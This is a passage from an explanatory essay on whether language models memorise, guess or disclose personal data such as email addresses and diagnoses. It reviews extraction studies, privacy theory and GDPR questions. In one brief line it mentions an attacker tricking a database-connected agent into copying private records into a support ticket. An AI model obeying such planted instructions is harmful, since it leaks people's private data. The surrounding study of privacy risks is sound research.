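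The inserted biographies show why the comparison with a model that never saw them matters. Many contain a nationality and a long random identifier. The researchers chose names that suited the nationalities, so such a model could often guess a nationality from a name, but not the identifier. Suppose the model trained with a biography gives the right nationality in 90% of its answers, and the model trained without it does so in 60%. Training on the biography then raises accuracy by only 30 percentage points. If the first model also gives the right identifier in 30% of its answers, and the second never does, training raises accuracy on the identifier by the same amount.

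**Retrieval** means the system fetched text containing the answer while replying, even if the model had also seen that text in training. The simplest test is to repeat the request with web search switched off. A company can also check its logs to see which pages its system opened. A link under the answer is weaker evidence, since the model might have given the same answer without the page.

Retrieved information can be false, so a wrong phone number may be an accurate copy of a misleading page. Rueda's *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* (2026) reports that Petrini described cases in which Google's AI summaries showed fake customer service numbers that scammers had put online. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that chatbots and search engines have sent people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks.

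**Guessing** means working out the answer from clues in the prompt and general patterns. A model that guesses should be right just as often about people who aren't in its training data, as long as their details follow the same patterns. Testers can check for guessing by asking about such people, or by removing the clues and seeing whether the right answers disappear.

**Invention** means producing an answer without information that connects it to the person or business asked about. A tester can check for this by asking for the phone number of a pharmacy that doesn't exist. If Gemini gave Fernando's number, it would have invented the connection to that pharmacy. Giving a different number each time would also suggest invention. A consistent answer wouldn't prove recall, though, because the model might tend to produce that number anyway.

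One answer can combine two of these processes. If a model memorised Fernando's number from an old directory and then gave it as the contact for a new pharmacy, it recalled the digits but invented the connection. The test with the nonexistent pharmacy could expose the false connection, but finding the source of the digits would require searching the training data.

### Working out facts from someone's writing

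Models can also infer facts about people from what those people write. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that large models could predict traits such as location, gender and income from Reddit posts. The models' accuracy reached 85%, according to Staufer. This figure needs a baseline for each trait, because guessing someone's gender by chance is much easier than guessing their city.

Attribute inference is a form of guessing and needs no memory of the person. Suppose Varnham posts on a gardening forum that heat makes her legs weak, that her vision blurred last spring and that she is waiting for another brain scan. Someone pastes the post into a chatbot and asks what might be wrong with its author. The model suggests multiple sclerosis. It could infer this from general medical knowledge alone, so removing the garden club's notice from its training data would not prevent the guess.

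Researchers can test for this kind of inference with posts by invented people, or by people who first wrote online after the model's knowledge cutoff. If the model identifies their traits equally well, it can do so without remembering the author. But if researchers leave out the post and ask about Varnham by name, a correct diagnosis is evidence of recall, provided that web search is off and the name gives little hint of the diagnosis.

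A model can also combine inference with memory during training. In the conversations inserted into *Hubble*'s training data, for instance, the speakers have invented personas and random usernames. A model might learn from someone's conversations to connect their username with a love of horses, even if no sentence states it. Its later answers about that username would then draw on training, but not on a memorised statement.

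### How much of an email address the prompt gives away

The strongest sceptical evidence about memorised contact details comes from *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), by Xiaoyu Luo, Yiyi Chen and colleagues. They argue that researchers have often mistaken guessing for memorisation because their prompts contained much of the answer. To measure this, they compare the target string $s$ with the prompt $p$:

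$$c(s,p)=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(\nu(s),\nu(p))}{|\nu(s)|}$$

Here $\nu$ puts both texts into a standard form, and $\mathrm{LCS}$ is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters they share. Dividing this length by the length of the target gives an overlap between 0 and 1. The standard form and the way of combining scores differ for email addresses and phone numbers.

Suppose someone asks a model for Ilse Varnham's email address and gives only her name. Without capitals, spaces and punctuation, her name becomes "ilsevarnham". The table shows the overlap for three usernames she might have, and for two other kinds of clue.

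| Clue in the prompt | Target | Longest shared run | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilse Varnham | ilse.varnham | 11 of 11 characters | 1.00 |
| Ilse Varnham | ivarnham | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| Ilse Varnham | pellgarden47 | 2 of 12 | 0.17 |
| Pell Harbor Garden Club | pellgarden47 | 6 of 12 | 0.50 |
| A fax number, 802-555-0143 | 802-555-0142 | 9 of 10 digits | 0.90 |

If Ilse Varnham's username is ilse.varnham, a model can guess her whole email address by joining her names with a dot and adding a common email provider. It would do the same for an invented person. Her name is almost no help in guessing a username like pellgarden47, so a correct answer would be much better evidence of recall. A prompt that includes the club's name reveals more of that username, which makes the same address a worse test.

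### The sceptical results in 32 languages

Luo, Chen and colleagues tested three models trained on mC4, a public multilingual web corpus. They found pages in 32 languages that contained an email address, a phone number and exactly one person's name. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an identifier and had it continue by greedy decoding.

| Parameters | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
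|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 0.23% (111) | 0.03% (17) |
| 1.3 billion | 0.75% (364) | 0.19% (91) |
| 13 billion | 1.08% (527) | 0.23% (118) |

These rates were already low, and in most successes the prompt contained strong clues. For the largest model, the average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it recovered and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the team counted only email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, recovery was close to zero. The models recovered phone numbers only when the team allowed high overlaps, such as 0.9. In many of these cases, the prompt contained a fax number or extension that differed from the target by one or two digits.

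Prompts built around the person's name produced even fewer successes. The largest model recovered about 0.06% of the email addresses and under 0.01% of the phone numbers. Of the 172 email addresses it recovered, 143 were Gmail addresses, and their usernames had an average overlap of 0.95 with the person's name. The few correct phone numbers were all in Russian, and in each case the digits also appeared in an email address in the prompt. For languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, the models succeeded only when the name was written in Latin letters.

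A control with data from outside the training set supports the guessing explanation. When the clues were strong, the models also produced correct identifiers they had not seen in training. The probability they gave the right answer rose with the overlap in much the same way for seen and unseen examples.

The team also asked the models for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without mentioning a person. They generated 20,000 outputs for each language and type of identifier. With the largest model, only 0.29% of the email addresses and 0.28% of the phone numbers were real. Luo, Chen and colleagues consider this negligible, partly because the output was often generic addresses starting with words like "info" or "service".

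But 0.28% amounted to 2,074 phone numbers, and the prompt named nobody, so clues in it can't explain them. Some would match real numbers by chance, and perhaps many did, because the model generated hundreds of thousands. To find out how many, researchers could check the output against a second list of equally plausible numbers that weren't in the corpus.

Eight membership inference methods also scored only between 0.5 and 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, at telling whether the model had trained on a passage containing an email address. This is weak evidence that the models had memorised nothing, because, as Staufer notes, current methods have often barely beaten chance in other studies too.

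### What high overlap leaves open

When overlap is high, a model could have guessed the answer, but it may still have memorised it. If the address with the username ilse.varnham appeared on a hundred pages, a model might have memorised it even though the overlap with her name would still be 1. Excluding such cases makes the remaining successes stronger evidence of memorisation, but it also misses some answers that the model had memorised.

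An earlier study, *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), offers a reason to think that guessing doesn't explain every correct answer. Most of the correct email addresses that the models produced with two types of prompt didn't come from verbatim memorisation. The researchers interpreted these successes as signs of association, and suggested that the models had learned the pattern of the addresses. Luo, Chen and colleagues would attribute similar successes mainly to guessing.

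But the 2023 study also found higher accuracy when a name and an email address had appeared together often in the training data. A naming convention alone would not produce this difference, because joining someone's first and last names is equally easy however often the address appeared. The study would need to compare common and rare pairs with equally guessable addresses to separate recall from guessing.

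### Addresses that are hard to guess

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, respond to the sceptical argument by removing the email addresses that are easiest to guess. They took pairs of names and addresses from the Enron emails and discarded any address that matched one of six patterns, such as first name, dot, last name, or first initial followed by last name. They selected 200 of the remaining pairs as targets.

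They also made up 100 people as decoys and gave them Enron addresses that didn't appear in the archive. The decoy usernames combined part of a name with a number. A model could produce the "right" address for a decoy only by chance.

The tests covered three models already trained to follow instructions: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with 671 billion. Each model received a person's name and a request for their Enron address, in several wordings. An address counted as recalled if it appeared within ten tries, using the best result for each person.

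The researchers then trained the models on 1,052 short factual questions with answers from Wikipedia. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. An answer scored 1 if it contained the correct fact and 0 if it was empty. Any other answer scored 0.1. None of the questions involved email addresses.

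| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 | 0.050 | 86.33% | 81.20% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.050 | 0.135 | 12.88% | 7.30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 | 0.370 | 8.78% | 8.78% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled 74 of 200 addresses, up from 31. Its refusal rate didn't change, so the increase didn't come simply from answering more often. Both Qwen models refused less often than before, but this is unlikely to explain their results. Qwen3-8B answered about 1.4 times as many requests, while its recall rose tenfold. The larger Qwen model answered about 6% more requests, and its recall rose by 170%.

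Recall of the decoys stayed at zero throughout training. The training also didn't noticeably reduce the models' scores on a 60-question general-knowledge test. Zhang and Mireshghallah conclude that the addresses were already stored in the models and that reinforcement learning made them easier to reach. This is the most plausible explanation, since the new training didn't contain the addresses. It also means a low recall rate before such training can greatly understate what a model has memorised.

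Zhang and Mireshghallah give an example of a factual question that asks for a named person's date of birth. This is personal data even if it appears on Wikipedia, though they describe the factual questions as free of personal information. Training a model to connect people's names with facts about them may prepare it especially well to connect names with addresses. A comparison with training only on facts about, say, rivers or chemical elements would help show how much the use of people's names mattered.

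### What the decoys can't rule out

The decoys are a weaker control than they appear, because they don't follow the same patterns as the targets. Removing six patterns may have left other guessable ones, such as a last name followed by a first initial. A model could guess some of those addresses from common conventions, but it would have little chance of guessing the arbitrary number in a decoy. Better decoys would use the same mixture of formats as the 200 targets. Zhang and Mireshghallah could also calculate the overlap for each address that DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled, to see how many were still easy to guess.

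Even for the numbered format, where none of the 100 decoys succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%. This is small compared with the rise in recall of 21.5 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1, but it matters more for Qwen3-8B, where recall rose by 4.5 points.

The researchers also asked each model, without giving it any names, to list Enron employees and their addresses. After the factual training, the number of real addresses rose from 50 to 83 for DeepSeek-V3.1, from 5 to 65 for the larger Qwen model, and from 0 to 16 for the smaller one. About 82% of the addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 listed were real both before and after training, so the increase wasn't just a side effect of listing more false addresses.

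They argue that this result avoids the problem of cues, since the prompt gave no target. But the prompt asked for names as well as addresses, so a model could recall an employee's name, write it and then use it to guess the address. The 200-name test excluded the most obvious addresses, so it is better evidence that a model had memorised the address itself.

For each model, the researchers reported the version with the highest recall during training. This tends to make the improvement look slightly larger than it would at a point chosen in advance, but it is unlikely to account for a jump from 31 addresses to 74.

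### How both results can hold

The two studies measured different populations of addresses. Luo, Chen and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of identifiers from web pages in 32 languages, many of which may have appeared only once. Zhang and Mireshghallah used only the Enron archive of workplace emails, which has been widely copied and is often included in training data. Repetition makes exact recall much more likely, so the Enron addresses are close to a worst case. Most ordinary email addresses can be hard to extract even if many Enron addresses are not.

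The models also differed in size. The largest in the sceptical study had 13 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion. Before the extra training, the smallest model in the Enron study recalled only one of the 200 addresses, even with ten tries. This is consistent with the sceptical study's finding that smaller models rarely recall answers that are hard to guess. However, the three models in the Enron study also came from different families and had different training data, so the increase in recall from one model to the next may not be due to size alone.

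The tasks weren't equally difficult either. Zhang and Mireshghallah told the models to give an Enron address, which revealed the part after the @ sign. They also allowed ten tries, while the main tests in the sceptical study used one greedy continuation, which can miss addresses that repeated tries would find.

Given these differences, both conclusions can be true. Many reported leaks of names and email addresses are probably guesses, but large models have also memorised some addresses that are hard to guess. The sceptical result is weak evidence that someone whose address appears in many copied documents is safe, and a recall rate of 37% for selected Enron addresses is a poor guide to the risk for someone whose address appeared on one web page.

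Neither study directly tested the kind of number involved in the Spanish case. The Enron study used only email addresses, and the sceptical study examined phone numbers in models smaller than today's leading chatbots. Fernando got calls because chatbots connected his real number with the wrong businesses, so a low recall rate would not have protected him.

### Testing statements that can be reworded

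Both methods compare exact strings, so neither can be applied unchanged to a statement like "Ilse Varnham has multiple sclerosis". The prompt may give away the diagnosis with almost no overlap in characters. If it mentions that Varnham takes a drug used almost only for MS, a model with medical knowledge can guess the answer. A question about whether she has MS contains the whole answer, and a model could be right by agreeing with whatever the question suggests.

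A suitable test would measure how predictable the fact is for someone absent from the model's training data. Researchers could invent people with similar names, ages, jobs and towns, ask the same questions about them, and subtract their average disclosure rate from the real person's. Staufer's use of altered names applies the same principle to the probabilities of fixed answers, but a test of paraphrase would apply it to freely written answers.

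Suppose a model gives MS as Varnham's diagnosis in 40 of 100 answers, and as the diagnosis of invented club secretaries in an average of 2 of 100. If web search was off, the 38-point difference would be strong evidence that the model had learned something about her. Now suppose her condition was high blood pressure, and the model mentioned it in 45 of 100 answers about her and 43 of 100 about the invented secretaries. The condition's frequency in the population would then explain almost all of the high rate.

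The model may therefore guess some statements about the decoys, or invented people, correctly. The decoys need attributes as common as those of the real people, and the test needs enough answers about them to establish how often the model is right by chance.

Vague statements are also more likely to be true by chance. "She has MS" is specific, "she has a neurological condition" is less so, and "she has had some health problems" would be true of many people. If testers count the vaguest statement as a disclosure about Varnham, they must also count it when the model says it about the invented people. Otherwise, the comparison would make ordinary guesses look like memory.

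The person or language model judging these answers shouldn't know which names are real. A judge who knew might treat a vague answer about a real person as a disclosure and the same answer about an invented person as a guess. Researchers should count false diagnoses separately, because a model that attributes illnesses to everyone will sometimes be right. False diagnoses can also harm people, and they raise different legal questions from true ones.

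For existing chatbots, these comparisons provide only indirect evidence, since a fact about a real person may be unusually easy to guess for reasons the testers overlooked. *Hubble* offers a way to check the method with invented people. It includes some models trained on paraphrases of the inserted texts and others trained without those texts. Researchers could ask both groups about the same people in new words and measure how much more often the first group disclosed each fact. If a test based on decoys gave a similar result, they would have better reason to use it on models whose training data they can't see.

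## Whether repeating public information violates privacy

The Pell Harbor Garden Club published Ilse Varnham's diagnosis and phone number on the open web. If a chatbot later tells someone that she has multiple sclerosis, a defender of the chatbot might argue:

1. The information was already public.
2. Nobody can disclose what is already public.
3. Repeating information about someone violates their privacy only if it discloses something.

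The chatbot would then have done Varnham no new harm. The last step often goes unstated, but the conclusion depends on it because repeating a fact could also do harm in other ways.

### The argument at its strongest

In the twentieth century, American cities distributed phone books that listed most residents' names, addresses and numbers. Novak (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* that people thought this entirely normal. If it was acceptable to print Varnham's number and address and deliver them to every home in town, it is hard to see why a chatbot shouldn't give out the number alone.

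Search engines are an even closer comparison. While the notice was online, anyone could have found it by searching for Varnham's name, and few people would say the search engine had wronged her. A chatbot that states the same fact only saves the user from having to open the notice.

Defenders add that models rarely repeat their training text. *LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026), a brief from the US think tank International Center for Law & Economics, reports that recent leading models reproduced about 1% to 4% of test passages when given the opening words. Stout argues that people with a large online presence, such as public figures, academics and journalists, are most at risk, and that models are unlikely to repeat a one-off detail about a private person. If so, models mostly repeat information that is already the easiest to find.

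*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support. Most of the strings that standard tests flagged as memorised contained no sensitive personal information, and a model trained on different data could also predict them. But the paper also notes that sensitive information tends to be less predictable than other text, so these tests are less likely to catch it.

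Some of the evidence that models rarely disclose memorised data is weaker than it looks. Stout estimates GPT-2's extraction rate at about 0.1% by dividing the number of memorised passages that Carlini and colleagues confirmed by the total number of samples they generated. But Carlini and colleagues inspected only a small fraction of those samples, so the true rate could be much higher. Subramani and colleagues also found that models can complete identifiers more often than Stout's figures suggest.

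Rarity also has little to do with whether repeating the notice is wrong, though it limits how many people a model affects. If a chatbot tells an insurer about Varnham's illness, it doesn't help her that this seldom happens to others. Stout himself writes that verbatim copying is "neither necessary nor sufficient for privacy risk", since a model can also reveal personal information in a paraphrase or translation. The low rates he cites exclude those disclosures.

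### How the information came to be online

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, distinguish text that anyone can access from text that people meant for everyone. A crawler copies accessible text whether or not it was meant for everyone. Some people post others' private details to harass them (doxing), and others make their own posts public by mistake. Lee and colleagues add that a hacker can steal someone's data and put it online.

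The Enron emails are in the Pile, but the employees who wrote them didn't choose to publish them. Brown and colleagues found one in which an employee shared his wife's social security number with a colleague to arrange insurance. His wife didn't work for Enron and hadn't written the email. In *Position*, Niloofar Mireshghallah and Tianshi Li cite a count of about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in Common Crawl's archive for December 2024. Any crawler could copy these, but their owners almost certainly didn't mean to make them public.

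Suppose Varnham told two friends on the club's committee about her diagnosis, and one of them wrote the notice without asking her. Her friend, not Varnham, would then have made the diagnosis public. Asking for consent before training wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the developer would probably have asked the club, which ran the website, and the club would have answered for her. Brown and colleagues make the same point about private messages, which often contain secrets about people who took no part in the conversation.

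Now suppose Varnham complains and the club deletes the notice in April. Once search engines drop the page, a stranger can no longer find it, but a model trained on a copy from March may still repeat it. Brown and colleagues describe such a model as an inadvertent archive. For someone who first asks about Varnham in June, the chatbot may be the only source, so it can disclose the information even though the notice was once public.

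A defender can reply that the fault lies with the hacker or the careless friend, and that a developer can't investigate how billions of pages came to be online. Many people also choose to publish their contact details. When Novak, a journalist, asked Gemini for his own phone number, it refused and suggested two email addresses that he had chosen to make public. This reply works well for a journalist's email address but is less convincing for a diagnosis, because the difficulty of checking consent is no reason to assume that Varnham gave it.

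### Contextual integrity

In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, people violate privacy when they pass on information in a way that breaks the norms of the setting where others shared it. She rejects a simple split between private and public information. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she uses the theory to argue that surveillance can violate privacy even in public places.

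The theory of contextual integrity has two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness cover what information belongs in a setting. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, Zimmer (2005) gives the example of patients, who tell their doctors about their physical condition but not their salary. Norms of distribution cover who may pass the information on, and to whom. Nissenbaum (2007) points out that lawyers and doctors have long followed such norms in their rules of confidentiality.

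Brown and colleagues list five features of a flow of information, and a change in any of them can change the privacy that people expect. The table compares the garden club's notice with a chatbot's answer to an employer who asks about Varnham.

| Feature | The club's notice | The chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ilse Varnham | Ilse Varnham |
| Type of information | Her diagnosis | Her diagnosis |
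| Sender | Her garden club | A company's chatbot |
| Recipient | Club members and neighbours | Someone deciding whether to hire her |
| Transmission principle, or the terms of sharing | To help people send a card or offer a lift | For any purpose the user has |

The subject and the type of information are the same, but everything else has changed. On this view, repeating a public fact can still disclose it, because telling it to a new audience on new terms can break the norms under which people first shared it.

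A changed flow of information doesn't always violate privacy. If a club member loses the notice and asks a chatbot how to offer Varnham a lift, the answer serves the original purpose. But the chatbot usually can't distinguish the club member from the employer.

According to Brown and colleagues, a model that preserves privacy must reveal private information only in the right contexts and to the right people. This requires recognising the information in any wording and working out who is entitled to it. People routinely remember secrets and judge when to mention them, so remembering isn't itself the problem.

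Brown and colleagues connect this judgment with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include saying as much as the situation calls for and keeping to what is relevant. If a visitor asked when the garden club meets, a neighbour who knew about Varnham's illness would probably not mention it, but a chatbot might reply, "There's no meeting in March, and the secretary has MS."

They also reject the idea that a fact stops being private once enough people know it. More than 300 journalists worked on the Panama Papers, a leak of records about offshore companies, for over a year before publishing anything. Similarly, an insurer isn't entitled to Varnham's diagnosis just because 50 club members know it.

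*Hubble* cites Brown and colleagues for the claim that people still expect privacy when developers train models on their public information. Brown and colleagues make a good case that people could reasonably expect this, but they argue from examples and didn't survey anyone, so their paper is much weaker evidence that people actually do.

Brown and colleagues propose training models only on text that people explicitly intended for public use, though they acknowledge that such text is difficult to separate out. The garden club, for example, did intend the public to read its notice, but probably had the people of Pell Harbor in mind.

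### Replies to contextual integrity

One objection to the theory is that norms are vague and keep changing. Novak notes that the phone number, once listed in a book in every home, is now "a closely guarded secret", while people freely post holiday photos that they might have kept private in the 1990s. If norms come only from habit, and people get used to chatbots that repeat anything online, the theory would no longer count this as a violation. This is a real difficulty, but it doesn't show that the practice is acceptable now. The phone book also fits the theory quite well, since it gave local households a way to call each other without disclosing details such as illnesses.

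Novak's informal test of several chatbots suggests that they follow only a rough version of such norms. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give him his private number. Grok refused even though it recognised that he was asking for his own. Perplexity did give his username on Signal, a messaging app. The refusals seem to have depended more on the type of information than on who was asking. A rule against giving out phone numbers would not stop a chatbot from disclosing Varnham's diagnosis to an employer.

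Another objection is that the theory could restrict too much. Historians and journalists often use a document for a purpose its writer never intended. Stout warns that strict rules could hold back useful technology to prevent marginal harms. His concern is strongest when the information is about someone in power. If Varnham were the mayor and had hidden an illness that kept her from working, residents would have a good reason to know. The theory can allow for this because public office has its own norms, but people will disagree about where those norms apply.

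Scholars have taken up the theory more widely than lawmakers have. According to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, most US state privacy law still relies on notice and choice, where companies describe their practices and people decide whether to accept them. Varnham might never have used the chatbot, in which case she would have received no notice and had no choice to make.

### Practical obscurity

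The US Supreme Court considered a similar argument about public information in 1989. A CBS journalist and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had asked the FBI for a man's criminal record, but only for the entries that were already matters of public record. A state commission had described his family's company as dominated by organised crime.

The FBI kept such summaries, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. It refused the request under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act for law enforcement records whose release could unreasonably invade someone's privacy.

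The Court sided with the government. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the opinion that there was "a vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and police stations and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The man had some privacy because the separate records took effort to find, and the Court called this practical obscurity. Stevens also noted that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries, even though the individual events in them were public.

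The U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) advised federal agencies that people can keep a privacy interest in information that has been publicly available somewhere. This contradicts the claim that repeating public information discloses nothing.

Varnham's notice was much easier to find than a file in a county courthouse, because a search for her name could have brought it up. Still, an employer who would never think to check a garden club's website might ask a chatbot for a short profile of her.

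The decision offers only limited support to critics of chatbots. It interprets a law about government records, and Stevens wrote in a footnote that whether someone could sue for invasion of privacy was a separate question. In another footnote, he wrote that a person who finds a fact in a public record may have a right to publish it. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Brennan, agreed with the result but not with a blanket rule for all rap sheets, giving the example of a candidate for Congress recently convicted of tax fraud.

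The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects that American court records have always been open unless a court sealed them, and that judges now treat easier access as more invasive. It adds that state courts citing the decision close records more often than they open them. Obscurity also protects people unevenly, since a large insurer could always pay someone to search the courthouses. But it deters casual enquiries, which a chatbot makes easy.

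### What changes when a model paraphrases

The argument that the information was already public is strongest when a user types the opening words of the garden club's notice and the model completes it, because that user probably already has the notice. A user who gets a paraphrase may have asked only about Varnham by name and never have seen the club's website, in which case the model has passed the information to someone new.

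Paraphrasing can also remove details that help a reader judge the information, as the notice shows. Researchers don't seem to have measured how often this happens.

Suppose a garden club posts a notice online saying that Ilse Varnham has MS and asking people to help her. A search result would show that the notice came from the club. If a chatbot says only "Ilse Varnham has MS", the reader can't tell whether the source was the club, a medical record or a rumour, or that the club was asking people to help her.

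The date can disappear as well. The notice reports that Varnham "has begun treatment", and a model that repeats this three years later makes old news sound current. Similarly, ChatGPT gave Novak a phone number and an address that he no longer used, apparently from a records request he had made in 2016. It did warn him that it couldn't confirm whether the number was current. ChatGPT seems to have found the document through a web search rather than memorised it.

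A summary may also leave out uncertainty. Suppose the notice had said that doctors suspected multiple sclerosis. A model that summarised this as "Varnham has MS" would present a suspicion as a diagnosis.

Or suppose the club announced in May that tests had ruled the disease out. A model trained in April couldn't include the correction. A later model's training data might contain ten copies of the original notice and one of the correction, all from different websites, and the model could still give the wrong diagnosis. A person searching the web would have a better chance of seeing both.

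Combining facts from several pages can reveal more than any one of those pages. Suppose a school newsletter mentions that Varnham drives a bus, and a property register gives her street. A model could write, "Ilse Varnham, a school bus driver who lives on Ferry Lane, is being treated for MS." Each fact was public, but no page had connected her illness with her job, and a parent or employer might care about that connection. The Supreme Court made a similar point about rap sheets when it wrote that the power of a compilation "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within". A model that copies a single passage exactly can't combine facts in this way.

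Paraphrase can also disclose a fact without stating it. Brown and colleagues imagine a woman who is getting divorced, and a friend who asks her about custody of her children. The question reveals the divorce to anyone who reads it. Likewise, model output that mentions Varnham's regular lifts to the clinic suggests that she is ill, even if it never names the disease.

Some paraphrases disclose less than the original. "An officer of a New England garden club is unwell" reveals almost nothing about Varnham. But vagueness can also do harm. If a model says only that Varnham is seriously ill, an insurer might imagine something worse than MS.

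### Whether memorisation is the main threat

Mireshghallah and Li call the threat of models repeating their pretraining data word for word "overrated". They argue that developers train models on huge and varied datasets, usually with few passes through the data, which leaves little chance to memorise rare text. They also cite Huang and colleagues to argue that models memorise less as their language skills improve late in training. This part of the argument is doubtful, because Huang and colleagues found more memorisation in later versions of a model.

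Mireshghallah and Li don't dismiss memorisation altogether. They consider it a real risk when developers fine-tune models on small datasets, and they accept that models can leak the meaning of a text without its wording. They are more concerned about three other threats:

- **Inference.** A model can work out private facts from harmless-looking material. In April 2025, people found that ChatGPT could often identify where someone had taken an ordinary photo.
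- **Aggregation.** A model can search the web and gather scattered facts about someone. ChatGPT's deep research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Websites often use pets' names as security questions, so this could help someone break into an account.
- **Agents.** A model that can use other software may pass on private data. In one case, an attacker tricked an agent with access to a company's database into copying private records into a support ticket.

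The paper gives little support to the argument that repeating public information can't violate privacy, as the example of the cat shows. The name was already on a public web page, so if the argument were right, it would be hard to explain what was wrong with finding it.

To show that researchers neglect these threats, Mireshghallah and Li collected 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They used GPT-4.1 to sort the papers by the kind of incident each could help identify or prevent.

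| Kind of incident | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A model gives out its training data | 48.4% |
| A provider exposes users' chats | 43.6% |
| A model infers personal attributes | 5.8% |
| An agent or similar system leaks private data | 2.0% |
| A model gathers scattered public facts | 0.2% |

The largest category in this count covers much more than exact copying. It includes research on membership inference, unlearning, model stealing and differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect a model, and it can reduce the risk of paraphrased disclosure as well as exact copying. The 48.4% figure therefore doesn't show that nearly half of privacy research is about models repeating text word for word.

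The figures for the smallest categories are also uncertain. In a check of 50 papers, GPT-4.1 sorted 96% correctly. If its error rate was the same across all the papers, it misplaced about 53, more than the roughly 29 in the agent and aggregation categories combined. The ten-year period also includes many years before chatbots could search the web or use other software, so these topics have a low share partly because they are new.

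Counting papers doesn't show which threat does the most harm. Mireshghallah and Li give examples of each kind of incident but don't estimate how many people each kind has affected. They may still be right that exact copying gets too much attention, but their argument is harder to extend to facts that a model has memorised and can reword, because these can make the other threats worse. For instance, a model that has memorised that Varnham is the secretary of a garden club can use that fact to choose a likely website to search for more about her.

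## Whether the law treats a trained model as holding personal data

Suppose Ilse Varnham lived in Ireland, where the GDPR applies, and asked a chatbot company to delete her diagnosis. If the company still has the garden club's notice in a training dataset, that copy is personal data and she can ask for its erasure. The trained model is a separate file of weights. Her rights to see, correct and erase information about her extend to those weights only if the model also holds personal data. Otherwise, they cover only the system's inputs, such as the training data, and its outputs.

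The difference matters most when a developer publishes the weights. A company that runs its own chatbot can try to stop it from mentioning Varnham's illness, but it can't do this for copies that other people have downloaded. Nolte, Finck and Meding argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) that if a model counts as personal data, anyone who uploads, downloads or fine-tunes it needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest. If the weights hold no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to sharing them.

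### The view that models store no personal data

In a 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a trained model doesn't hold personal data. As Nolte and colleagues summarise it, the authority reasoned that training turns personal data into abstract mathematical representations, and that a model learns only how tokens relate to one another. In 2023, Denmark's authority had compared models to statistical reports. A table of average incomes, for example, isn't personal data, even though it is calculated from individual tax returns.

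Varnham still has some rights under Hamburg's position. If a chatbot writes that she has MS, the reply discloses personal data whether it copies the notice or rewords it, and she can take this up with the company that runs the chatbot. But on this view, neither an exact copy nor a paraphrase shows that the model's weights contain her data.

The comparison with a statistical report is weak. Nobody can work out one person's income from a national average, but large models in the Enron experiment reproduced individual email addresses that were hard to guess. If the learned relations between tokens are specific enough to produce someone's address, they carry the same information as the address. The comparison works better for a person mentioned on only one page that appeared once in the training data, because the weights may contain only general patterns from that page.

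### The European test for an anonymous model

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent use of the GDPR across Europe, rejected a general rule on whether trained models hold personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in a mathematical form that differs from the original text but retains its information. Data protection authorities must therefore judge each model separately.

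The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. For a model to count as anonymous, two things must both be so unlikely as to be insignificant:

1. Someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods.
2. Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. Which means are reasonably likely depends on the cost and time involved, the technology available and any other information that could help. Authorities may therefore need stronger evidence that a model holds no personal data if it is open to the public than if only the company's employees can use it.

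Paraphrase counts under this test because the test concerns information about people rather than exact wording. The EDPB points out that the GDPR's definition of personal data covers "any information". A model that readily reveals Varnham's MS in new words would fail, even if it could never reproduce the notice. A company that had tested only for exact copies would have little evidence about this risk. The board also warns that passing tests against known attacks shows resistance only to those attacks.

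The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning any person whose data is involved, so a low average rate of memorisation doesn't meet the standard. Suppose a company questions its model about 10,000 randomly chosen people from the training data and finds no disclosures. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 people if the training data covered ten million. The board gives no figure for what counts as insignificant.

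The result of such a test can also change after release. In the Enron experiment, further training on unrelated factual questions made models output addresses that they had rarely or never given before. Anyone with the weights could attempt similar training, so showing that a model holds no personal data is harder for a developer that publishes the weights than for one that offers only a chatbot.

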